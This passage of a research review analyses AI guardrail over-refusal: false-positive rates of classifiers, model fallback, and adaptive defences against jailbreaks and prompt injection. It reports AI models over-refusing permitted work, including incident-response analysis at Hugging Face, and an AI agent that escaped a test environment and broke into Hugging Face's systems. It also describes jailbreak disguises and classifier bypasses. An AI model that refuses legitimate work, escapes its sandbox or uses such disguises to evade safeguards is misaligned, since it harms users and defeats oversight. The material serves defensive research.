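One of Jordan's experiments supports this account. Most of the benchmark prompts that the models refused asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had sometimes refused such a prompt and sometimes answered it, and had the prompt rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the 265 every time. A model that reacted only to alarming topics would have kept refusing. Usable material can do more harm, so it makes sense to be more careful with it. However, the rewriting also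 changed the wording, and Jordan didn't test rewrites that still asked for usable material.

Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish a cautious threshold from poor judgement. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, *F* the share of harmless ones, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

separation: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

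threshold: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A larger *d′* means the model is better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. A lower *c* means it refuses more of both. If over-refusal comes only from the threshold, a developer can reduce it only by letting more harmful requests through. If some of it occurs because the model distinguishes the two poorly, better training could reduce both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

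*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured both quantities in 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The average *c* was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering. Separation changed much less. At a typical *d′* of 2.4, this change in *c* would lower the refusal of harmless requests from 6.7% to 4.0% and the refusal of harmful ones from 82% to 74%. Clearer instructions made models refuse more without reliably improving their separation.

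The models differed widely on both measures, so threshold can't be the whole explanation. The three newest commercial models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to say much about any one of them.

Jordan's figures allow a rough comparison of two current models. GPT-5 mini refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject and 97.4% of the harmful ones in StrongREJECT, which gives a separation (*d′*) of 2.3 and a threshold (*c*) of −0.8. Gemini 3 Flash refused 15.2% and 94.9%, which gives a *d′* of 2.7 and a *c* of −0.3. If GPT-5 mini kept its separation but had Gemini's threshold, it would refuse about 20% of the harmless prompts and 93% of the harmful ones. By this estimate, the difference in threshold accounts for about three quarters of the difference in over-refusal, and Gemini's better separation accounts for the rest.

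Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers across their 21 models (*r* = −0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both, refusing 0.8% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and giving harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a Hindi model, had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%). If the models had differed only in their refusal threshold, those that refused more harmless prompts would have given fewer harmful answers. However, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier OR-Bench result in which models that rejected more harmful prompts also over-refused more. The two studies measured different things, since Al Hasan and Biswas counted a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe even if the model hadn't refused. A correlation across models also doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed one model's threshold.

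A model's measured refusal threshold may be one that nobody chose. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports in its title a shift that would be hard to defend as policy, because a blank image reveals nothing about the user's purpose.

Replacing a word with a synonym tests more directly whether a refusal comes from a deliberate threshold or a malfunction. A deliberate threshold depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and neither changes when "terminate" replaces "kill" in a question about software. Refusals that disappear after such a change are therefore errors, unless attackers prefer the original word. By this test, some of the over-refusal in Zhang and colleagues' open models is a malfunction. The refusals that remained could have either cause.

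Researchers could run the same test on current commercial models, using prompts that experts have confirmed are harmless, and check whether refusals are most common where a harmful answer would do the most damage. A deliberate policy might explain many refusals about dangerous chemicals, but not a refusal to talk to someone about their heritage. Developers could provide the most direct evidence by publishing, before they release a model, how heavily they weighted each kind of error and what refusal rates they expected. If the model refused confirmed harmless requests much more often than expected, the choice of threshold would not explain the excess.

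## 2025 and 2026: false alarms from guardrails in live service

Benchmark refusal rates come from prompts that researchers chose because they look harmful, so they don't measure how often ordinary users run into false alarms. Usually only a guardrail's operator can measure that, because it requires real traffic. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and cover separate classifiers, not refusals that the model writes itself.

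### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. Language models write examples of blocked and allowed content, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

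On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise in the refusal rate amounts to only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The successor is the work of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They changed the design in three steps:

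1. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt, because some harmful answers look harmless alone.
2. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one.
3. A linear probe takes over the screening. It is a linear classifier that works on numbers the guarded model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing.

For exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

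The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They also weight the error at each position in the answer in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. Errors therefore count most where the score is highest, and even one high score in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty. This is appropriate because one flag stops the rest of the answer.

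| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer judged separately | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be due to the new architecture. The two figures also measure different things, since the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% a share of requests. The rate is also partly the developers' choice, because for several of these systems they set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

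In the red-teaming, participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one such vulnerability in the final system, and it didn't work on all eight questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, four of which worked on all eight. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The final system is probably stronger, but the count alone doesn't prove it.

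Wang and colleagues propose judging guardrails on three things: security (how many attacks succeed), efficiency (the added delay and memory use) and utility (the false positive rate). They criticize most evaluations for looking mainly at security. No system in the table is best on all three. The plain cascade refused the fewest requests, while the final system refused about 40% more but used one-eighth as much computation.

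The cascade also works somewhat like a second signal. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which let about 99% of it through. The probe's judgements differed more from a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' judgements differed from each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This fits Prediction 6's condition that the second signal be largely independent of the first.

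### Precision at the published rates

None of these rates is a false positive rate. Each is the share of all requests that the classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly, which is the denominator in the formula for precision. If *F* is the flag rate, then

precision = *bd* / *F*

The base rate *b* and the detection rate *d* on live traffic are unknown. The table below assumes that the classifiers detect 95% of harmful requests and treats the 0.38% from 2025 as if it were a flag rate per request.

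| Assumed base rate | False share of blocks at *F* = 0.38% | False share of blocks at *F* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 81% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 94% | 53% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 88% | 5% |

At the 2026 rate, most blocks are false if fewer than about 1 in 3,800 requests are harmful. At the 2025 rate, the threshold is about 1 in 500. A lower detection rate would raise the share of false blocks.

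Serious attempts to get help with a weapon of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than 1 in 3,800, so Prediction 1 holds comfortably if only those attempts count as harmful. But curious people and amateur testers also ask questions that break the same rules. If those count too, the base rate could be high enough for most blocks to be correct. People would have to judge a sample of blocked requests to find out.

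### Claude Fable 5 and fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, but has much stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model can answer instead. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5.

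Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. The same post announced a retrained classifier that stopped a recently reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

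Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was among those who reported false alarms, and some users got one on their first message. Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad.

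The best evidence on Prediction 1 comes from biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends).

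For every 1,000 biology fallbacks from the original classifier, the new one would produce about 150 on the same traffic. If the new classifier misses little that the original caught correctly, about 850 of those 1,000 fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard, so the original's precision was at most about 15%. Prediction 1 therefore seems to have held for the original classifier at launch. This is weak evidence about what a guardrail can achieve, because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly the whole subject.

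### Partial answers and extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI has made refusal less all-or-nothing by changing how it trains the model itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a model that learns to choose between a full answer, general information without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns

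reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Take a question whose full answer would be dangerous. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and earn 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

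Unsafe answers from the newer approach tended to be less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so safety training may explain only part of the gap. The results don't provide a false positive rate for ordinary traffic because all the prompts came from sensitive subjects and the helpfulness scores give credit for suggesting alternatives.

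OpenAI also runs separate classifiers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was sending flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity, and that users had reported dozens of false alarms. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an automated check that delays the answer. The user can wait or retry with a weaker model. pH also slowed down whatever it flagged, but its delay was itself the defence, while OpenAI uses the delay to collect more evidence before deciding whether to show the answer.

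If an account sends many requests that look risky, the extra checks can temporarily apply to all its requests, even those on unrelated subjects. Security professionals are more likely than most people to trigger this, and clicking thumbs-down doesn't lift the checks immediately.

### The cost of each false alarm

| Response to a flagged request | Result for a harmless user |
|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer |
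| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model |
| Extra check | A delay, then the full answer if the check clears it |
| Partial answer | General information without the details |

Let *L* be the share of an answer's value that a false alarm destroys. The total loss to harmless users is then proportional to the number of false alarms multiplied by *L*. A refusal has an *L* of 1. If a weaker model's answer is worth 90% as much as the original, *L* is 0.1, and an operator could send ten times as many harmless requests to the weaker model as it could refuse for the same total loss.

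Anthropic seems to have used fallback in roughly this way. It told developers that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards for robustness first, and that using fallback for every biology and cybersecurity topic let it release the model's other abilities sooner. Anthropic introduced fallback and a wider safety margin together, so its figures can't show whether fallback reduced total harm, which Prediction 6 requires. Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison supports that prediction better.

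*L* also varies widely between users. Someone revising for a school biology exam may not notice the switch. For drug developers, *L* may be close to 1, since Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for their work. Fallback also makes models harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Professional testers also had trouble telling which model they were getting.

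### The refusal at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, though Hugging Face didn't know this at first. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried leading commercial models. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' guardrails blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own computers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified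 the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic classed log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign, and said that blocks in that category were likely to be false positives. By that definition, Fable's refusal was a false alarm. Still, the requests contained working attack code, which could closely resemble material that Anthropic means to block. It is also unclear whether a classifier or the model itself refused.

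Falling back from Fable to Opus would have helped little, because Opus also refused much of the work. A graded response makes a false alarm less harmful only if the fallback model will do the work.

The security research group Cisco Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face did not say how long the delay lasted, and said that using AI had cut the analysis from days to hours. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need tools that won't refuse during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his company said in its disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safety measures. Cisco Talos points out that most organizations would have found it harder to switch, because hosting such models is Hugging Face's business.

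The case also fits Prediction 4, since an attacker could submit the same logs and ask the same questions. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which reduces restrictions for approved security professionals, provides a second signal that doesn't depend on the user's word. But approval isn't automatic, so an organization would need to get it before an incident.

### What operators' figures leave out

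An operator can easily count the requests it blocks but has trouble telling which blocks were mistakes. Some users complain, but others reword the request, go to a competitor or give up, and the operator may never learn that they had a good reason to ask. If Hugging Face had switched models without saying anything, its blocked requests could have looked like thwarted attacks.

Anthropic's 0.05% figure only partly avoids this problem. It comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifier scored real traffic without blocking anything, so users had no reason to change their behaviour. Once a classifier starts blocking, some harmless users will rephrase and try again, and a single misunderstanding may produce several flags, which the 0.05% doesn't include.

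An average rate can also be far lower than the rate for one group of users. If 1% of requests came from biologists and those requests accounted for every flag, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although the second stage may correct many of those errors.

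Whether a rate counts sessions or requests matters just as much. If each session contains 20 requests and flags are independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions means the classifiers flag about 0.26% of requests. If each session is a single request, they flag 5%. The rate after the 85% fall in biology fallbacks is also unknown, because Anthropic gave no starting rate. OpenAI says only that it expects its cybersecurity safeguards to affect a small portion of traffic.

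Operators also decide what counts as a false positive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including requests about biology. It says the categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. But in August, Fable 5 still blocked dual-use biology requests on purpose. If Anthropic counts those blocks as correct, its false positive rate excludes vaccine researchers whose legitimate questions go to a weaker model.

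Outsiders can run their own tests, but an operator can change a classifier without changing the model or telling anyone. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a personal study that used harmless academic questions, therefore warns that its rates are a snapshot. Cisco Talos recommends that organizations track how often models refuse their staff. An organization usually knows why its staff made a request, so it can recognize false alarms that the operator would miss.

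## 2024 to 2026: guardrails that learn from new attacks

Attackers can often get past a guardrail by changing the form of a harmful request but not its meaning. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's guardrail LlamaGuard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain English, but when the same requests were disguised, it caught 50% inside a text template, 20% inside program code, and 12% in a simple encoding.

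*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a similar drop. Qwen3Guard-8B gave the right verdict on 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but on only 33.8% of 145 prompts that the researchers created for the study. All the other guardrails they tested also did worse on the new prompts. Some of the gap may be due to the guardrails having been trained on the public prompts. If so, the 91.0% overstates Qwen3Guard-8B's ability.

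These guardrails were static. Developers have tried three main ways to make a guardrail adaptive: retraining it whenever an input looks unlike its training data, retraining it on confirmed failures, or leaving the classifier unchanged and storing descriptions of past attacks in a separate memory. Some developers took the idea from immunology, and *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes immunity as a model for AI safety in general.

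### Retraining on unfamiliar inputs

Anomalies trigger learning in AdaptiveGuard. Yang and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, tiny by current standards, and trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labeled safe or unsafe.

For each new prompt, AdaptiveGuard takes a list of numbers, *f*, from inside the model as a summary of the text. It then measures how far *f* is from the average for safe prompts and from the average for unsafe ones. The distance to class *c* is

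*d_c* = √[(*f* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ_c*)]

where *μ_c* is the class average and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary, separately and together. A departure counts for more in a direction where prompts seldom vary. AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as anomalous if its distance to the nearer average is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts. Each anomaly triggers a small update, which trains a few added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

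To test AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues turned 1,050 harmful prompts into ten kinds of jailbreak. The guardrail flagged about 95% of the jailbreaks as anomalous. It needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new kind, while LlamaGuard needed four with the same training method. In another test, one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten kinds in turn and caught every held-out example of each kind when tested just after learning it. This doesn't show that it could still detect the first kind after learning the tenth.

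After the updates, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on familiar prompts by a measure called F1, and the score had moved by no more than 0.4 points during training. F1 combines the detection rate with precision:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of harmful prompts the guardrail catches, *FP* the number of harmless prompts it flags, and *FN* the number of harmful prompts it misses. The test set had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 80%. A guardrail could score 85% either by catching 74% of the harmful prompts and flagging no harmless ones, or by catching every harmful prompt and flagging about 70% of the harmless ones. The steady score is a sign that AdaptiveGuard didn't forget its earlier training, but it is a poor measure of over-blocking.

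The anomaly trigger also makes errors. Its published precision implies that it flagged about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%. If 1 request in 1,000 were a new jailbreak, only about 3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by updating the guardrail only on jailbreaks that the trigger had correctly flagged. They don't describe a step for recognizing harmless anomalies in live use.

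A system that treated every anomaly as an attack would learn to block unusual harmless requests (Prediction 2). Every unfamiliar input in the experiment was an attack, so it can't show whether AdaptiveGuard would do this. A guardrail that learned to block all encoded text would have done as well.

The trigger can also miss harm that looks ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on statements that assign a territory to the wrong country, often in passing in an otherwise trivial question. Their form was ordinary, so the trigger never fired, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 was 18.80 out of 100. The trigger also never fired on confident but dangerous safety advice, where the F1 was 70.05. On three new kinds of jailbreak, the F1 was between 92 and 95, but Ming and colleagues had let AdaptiveGuard learn from all the training examples, including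 those the trigger hadn't flagged.

The developers of a competing system reported these results, but the explanation is plausible, and Aickelin and colleagues made the same point about computer networks in 2003.

### Retraining on confirmed failures

Ming and colleagues' own system, SESG, updates a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. It has been part of Sangfor's production process since April 2026. Each round of updating has five steps:

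1. Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is missing a new kind of jailbreak or a new category of harm. They describe it, including where the harmless cases begin, and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. Another program checks the labels, then runs the current guardrail eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong even once or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
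4. The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples it kept from this round and all earlier rounds.
5. The new guardrail goes into service if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise the system trains it further or writes new examples. After a second failure, people take over.

SESG also looks for unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't retrain on them automatically. It measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and groups the most distant conversations. Once a group has 30 members, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. This avoids the mistake in Prediction 2, because an unfamiliar request leads to an investigation instead of a block.

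The harmless examples in step 2 are meant to prevent over-blocking. For a new category of harm, they all concern the same topic as the harmful ones. In the gambling round, the harmful examples helped people bet or cheat, while the harmless ones discouraged gambling or discussed it for research. Like Xue and colleagues' near-misses, these harmless examples keep the guardrail from learning to block every mention of the topic. For a new jailbreak technique, SESG puts harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful.

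Ming and colleagues give detection and false positive rates for two of the threats.

| Requests | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 42.58% | 98.88% | 17.79% | 1.50% |
| Role-play | 97.38% | 97.70% | 66.87% | 1.71% |

The original guardrail missed most of the harmful gambling requests. For role-play, it caught nearly all the harmful requests but also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. One harmless request was for the model to play a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation. Retraining removed most errors of both kinds.

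When Ming and colleagues left the easy examples out of the training set, the false positive rate on gambling was 8.77% instead of 1.50%, and the detection rate was also lower. The remaining examples were all mistakes the guardrail had made, and most were errors in the same direction, so the training set was unbalanced.

None of these percentages is a rate for live traffic. The harmless test cases include requests that the guardrail had wrongly flagged in service and others that staff wrote to probe the same boundary. Deliberately including the old guardrail's mistakes makes it look worse and exaggerates the improvement. The samples were also fairly small. The 1.50% is 6 of 399 harmless gambling requests, and the 1.71% is 11 of 643 harmless role-play requests.

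On XSTest, whose requests come from outside Sangfor, the guardrail's F1 rose from 79.74 to 82.68 over six rounds, with a peak of 83.70 in the fourth. This is reassuring, since the score would probably have fallen if the guardrail had learned to block more and more harmless look-alikes. But F1 can also rise when a guardrail catches more harmful prompts and still blocks just as many harmless ones. Six of the eight static guardrails in the comparison also scored higher than SESG's final version on this test.

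### Evidence on indistinguishable requests

Prediction 4 is that a guardrail with a fixed representation can't catch some harmful inputs without blocking harmless ones. SESG's result for gambling goes against this prediction, because retraining raised the detection rate and lowered the false positive rate using the same text as before. The original guardrail's errors were due to poor training, not to a lack of information in the text.

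However, Sangfor's staff could read the gambling requests and write a rule that separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The prediction is about requests that people can't separate by reading them, such as the locksmith's question and the burglar's. A test set labeled from the text alone leaves out such requests or labels them arbitrarily.

The labels also depend on policy. SESG's harm categories follow the content rules where its customers operate, and they include denying fundamental state institutions and damaging the country's reputation. Someone who rejected those rules would count some blocks labeled correct as false positives.

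### Repeated attacks and new kinds of attack

SESG's results allow a direct test of the first half of Prediction 5, that memory of past attacks stops repeats better than it stops new kinds of attack. After each round, Ming and colleagues measured F1 on the threat they had just added and on the threats they had not yet added.

| Round | Threat added | F1 gain on that threat | Average F1 gain on threats not yet added |
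|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewriting in classical Chinese | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 74.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 29.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | Gambling | 38.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Role-play | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Mathematical notation | 28.3 | None left |

The gains on new kinds of attack were tiny by comparison, which supports the prediction. But the comparison is somewhat biased towards the prediction, because Sangfor added threats that the guardrail then in service was still missing. If training on one threat had also fixed another, the second would never have been added to the list.

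The guardrail did generalize within each type of attack. After six rounds, it scored between 92 and 97 when Ming and colleagues tested it on other researchers' published versions of the three jailbreak techniques. It had therefore learned something about each technique beyond the wording of Sangfor's examples.

Scores on earlier threats also stayed above 96 in the final version, probably because SESG retrains on all the accumulated examples. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that training a guardrail only on the newest threat can make it worse at detecting older ones. It proposes a separate classifier for each threat, with a router that sends each request to the relevant ones. This preserves what the older classifiers have learned, but each new classifier can add false positives unless the router sends it few harmless requests.

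The evidence on the second half of Prediction 5 is more limited. SESG trains on harmless requests that resemble each attack, and false positives fell in both tests that measured them. This fits the prediction's condition that such examples can keep blocking from widening. But Ming and colleagues didn't run SESG without these examples, so false positives may have fallen for other reasons.

SESG completes a round in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In about two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly. Two of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, the lead author was an intern there, and Sangfor's staff built the test sets, so an outside check of these figures would be useful.

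### Updating the model itself

A system can also confirm its own failures. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that collects examples of jailbreaks while the model is in use. The paper cites a 2024 finding by Alwin Peng and colleagues that a few examples of a jailbreak can be enough to defend against it. The method treats a jailbreak as a pathogen and trains the language model itself, rather than a separate guardrail, to refuse similar requests.

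After the model answers a request, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is classified as harmful, the system pairs the request with a refusal and trains the model on the pair. This is closer to danger theory than to negative selection, because the trigger is evidence of a harmful answer, and a strange request with a harmless answer shouldn't set it off. However, the user still receives the harmful answer that triggers the training.

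Training a model on refusals alone could teach it to refuse everything, so Yu and colleagues pair each refusal with a batch of 40 ordinary questions and their normal answers. Over the whole test, immunization cut the success rate of one text-based attack from 99.2% to 2.6% on Llama 2 and from 94.3% to 1.0% on Llama 3. The attack never succeeded in the second half of the test. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2 and stayed at 0.2% on Llama 3.

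In the main version of the system, the classifier reads a part of the model that the refusal training doesn't change. In a variant where the training did change the part the classifier relied on, Llama 3 refused 19.7% of harmless requests instead of 0.2%, despite the mix of ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues attribute such increases to damage to the classifier, which then mistakes more harmless requests for attacks, so the model learns to refuse them.

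The main version had a milder problem with another attack. Immunization reduced the attack's success from 21.5% to 7.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 2.7%. These requests all came from the same general collections as the classifier's harmless training examples, so they don't test how the system handles unfamiliar requests or harmless ones that resemble attacks.

Yu and colleagues also tested how well resistance to one attack carried over to another, using two attacks that hide text in images. After the model had learned to resist the simpler attack, they stopped the training and tried the more complex one, which still succeeded 84.3% of the time. When they reversed the order, the simpler attack never succeeded. Prediction 5 therefore held in only one direction. Training on a complex attack may protect against simpler attacks of the same kind, much as an immune response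 to one microbe can protect against similar ones.

### AgentAntibody

A guardrail with a memory can adapt without any retraining. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guardrail fixed and stores reusable lessons from occasional user reports. Its rationale is that failures in deployment are too sparse, and repeated training too impractical, for regular updates.

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It borrows from immunology and cites both the 1994 negative-selection paper and LISYS. The system defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

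Its memory consists of records called antibodies. Each describes a pattern of attack in general terms:

- what the text is trying to make the agent do, how it tries, and how this relates to the user's task
- conditions that should hold if it is an attack
- exclusions, which are conditions that make a similar request harmless
- a threshold for a match, and a response.

A language model compares incoming text with an antibody and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of the three parts of the pattern, *s_i*, *s_m* and *s_g*. The strength of the match is

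*C* = (*s_i* + *s_m* + *s_g*)/3 × *G*

where *G* is 0 if any exclusion holds, and otherwise the share of the attack conditions that hold.

In Weng and colleagues' example, a user has asked an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and someone outside the company emails to ask for the report. The scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, and both attack conditions hold, so *C* is 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.75. The agent finds the report but asks the user before sending it. If the user had already authorized the transfer, an exclusion would have applied and *C* would have been 0.

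The exclusions partly serve the same purpose as tolerization in LISYS, but they are much more selective. AgentAntibody can keep an antibody that matches something harmless and add an exception, instead of deleting the antibody.

User feedback acts as a second signal, though it usually comes after the event. If the user reports that an attack succeeded, AgentAntibody creates a new antibody or strengthens the one that failed. If the user reports a false positive, it adds an exclusion, narrows the pattern or raises the threshold. It treats silence after a block as only weak evidence of an attack, which can't change the response or the threshold. Unlike LISYS, AgentAntibody therefore won't lose a good detector because nobody responded, but it may keep a bad one if nobody reports its false positives.

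### Results from 80 attacks

Weng and colleagues tested the system on nine agents, each of which faced 80 attacks. The system's memory started empty, and 35.0% of the first 5 attacks succeeded. Over all 80 attacks the rate was 6.1%, but this includes the first five, and only about 4% of the attacks after those succeeded. By the end, memories held an average of only 2.44 antibodies, so most of the later attacks matched a pattern the system already had.

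The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In the table, the first number is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are public benchmarks, while Weng and colleagues created LatentBoundaryBench.

| Version | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | LatentBoundaryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
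| Full system | 3.8%, 57.5% | 11.7%, 42.8% | 2.5%, 99.0% |
| Aborts the task on every match | 2.8%, 13.8% | 7.5%, 12.3% | 2.5%, 21.0% |
| Remembers exact text only | 10.4%, 51.6% | 27.5%, 45.3% | 100%, 99.5% |

The second row is good evidence for the part of Prediction 6 about graded responses. On AgentDojo, aborting the task on every match stopped one more attack in every 100 but lost about 44 more tasks. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 44 times as much harm as a lost task. On AgentDyn the ratio was about 7, and on LatentBoundaryBench aborting had no benefit. However, Weng and colleagues didn't compare the graded responses with a better threshold, which a full test of the prediction would require.

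The third row supports Prediction 5. A memory of exact text stopped none of the attacks on LatentBoundaryBench, presumably because no two attacks had the same wording. But the full system's success doesn't show that it can handle new kinds of attack. Each agent on that benchmark had only two rules to learn, such as asking before paying someone new. If 2.5% of the 80 attacks on each agent succeeded, each agent failed about twice, possibly once for each rule. The other 78 attacks would then have been repeats in different words.

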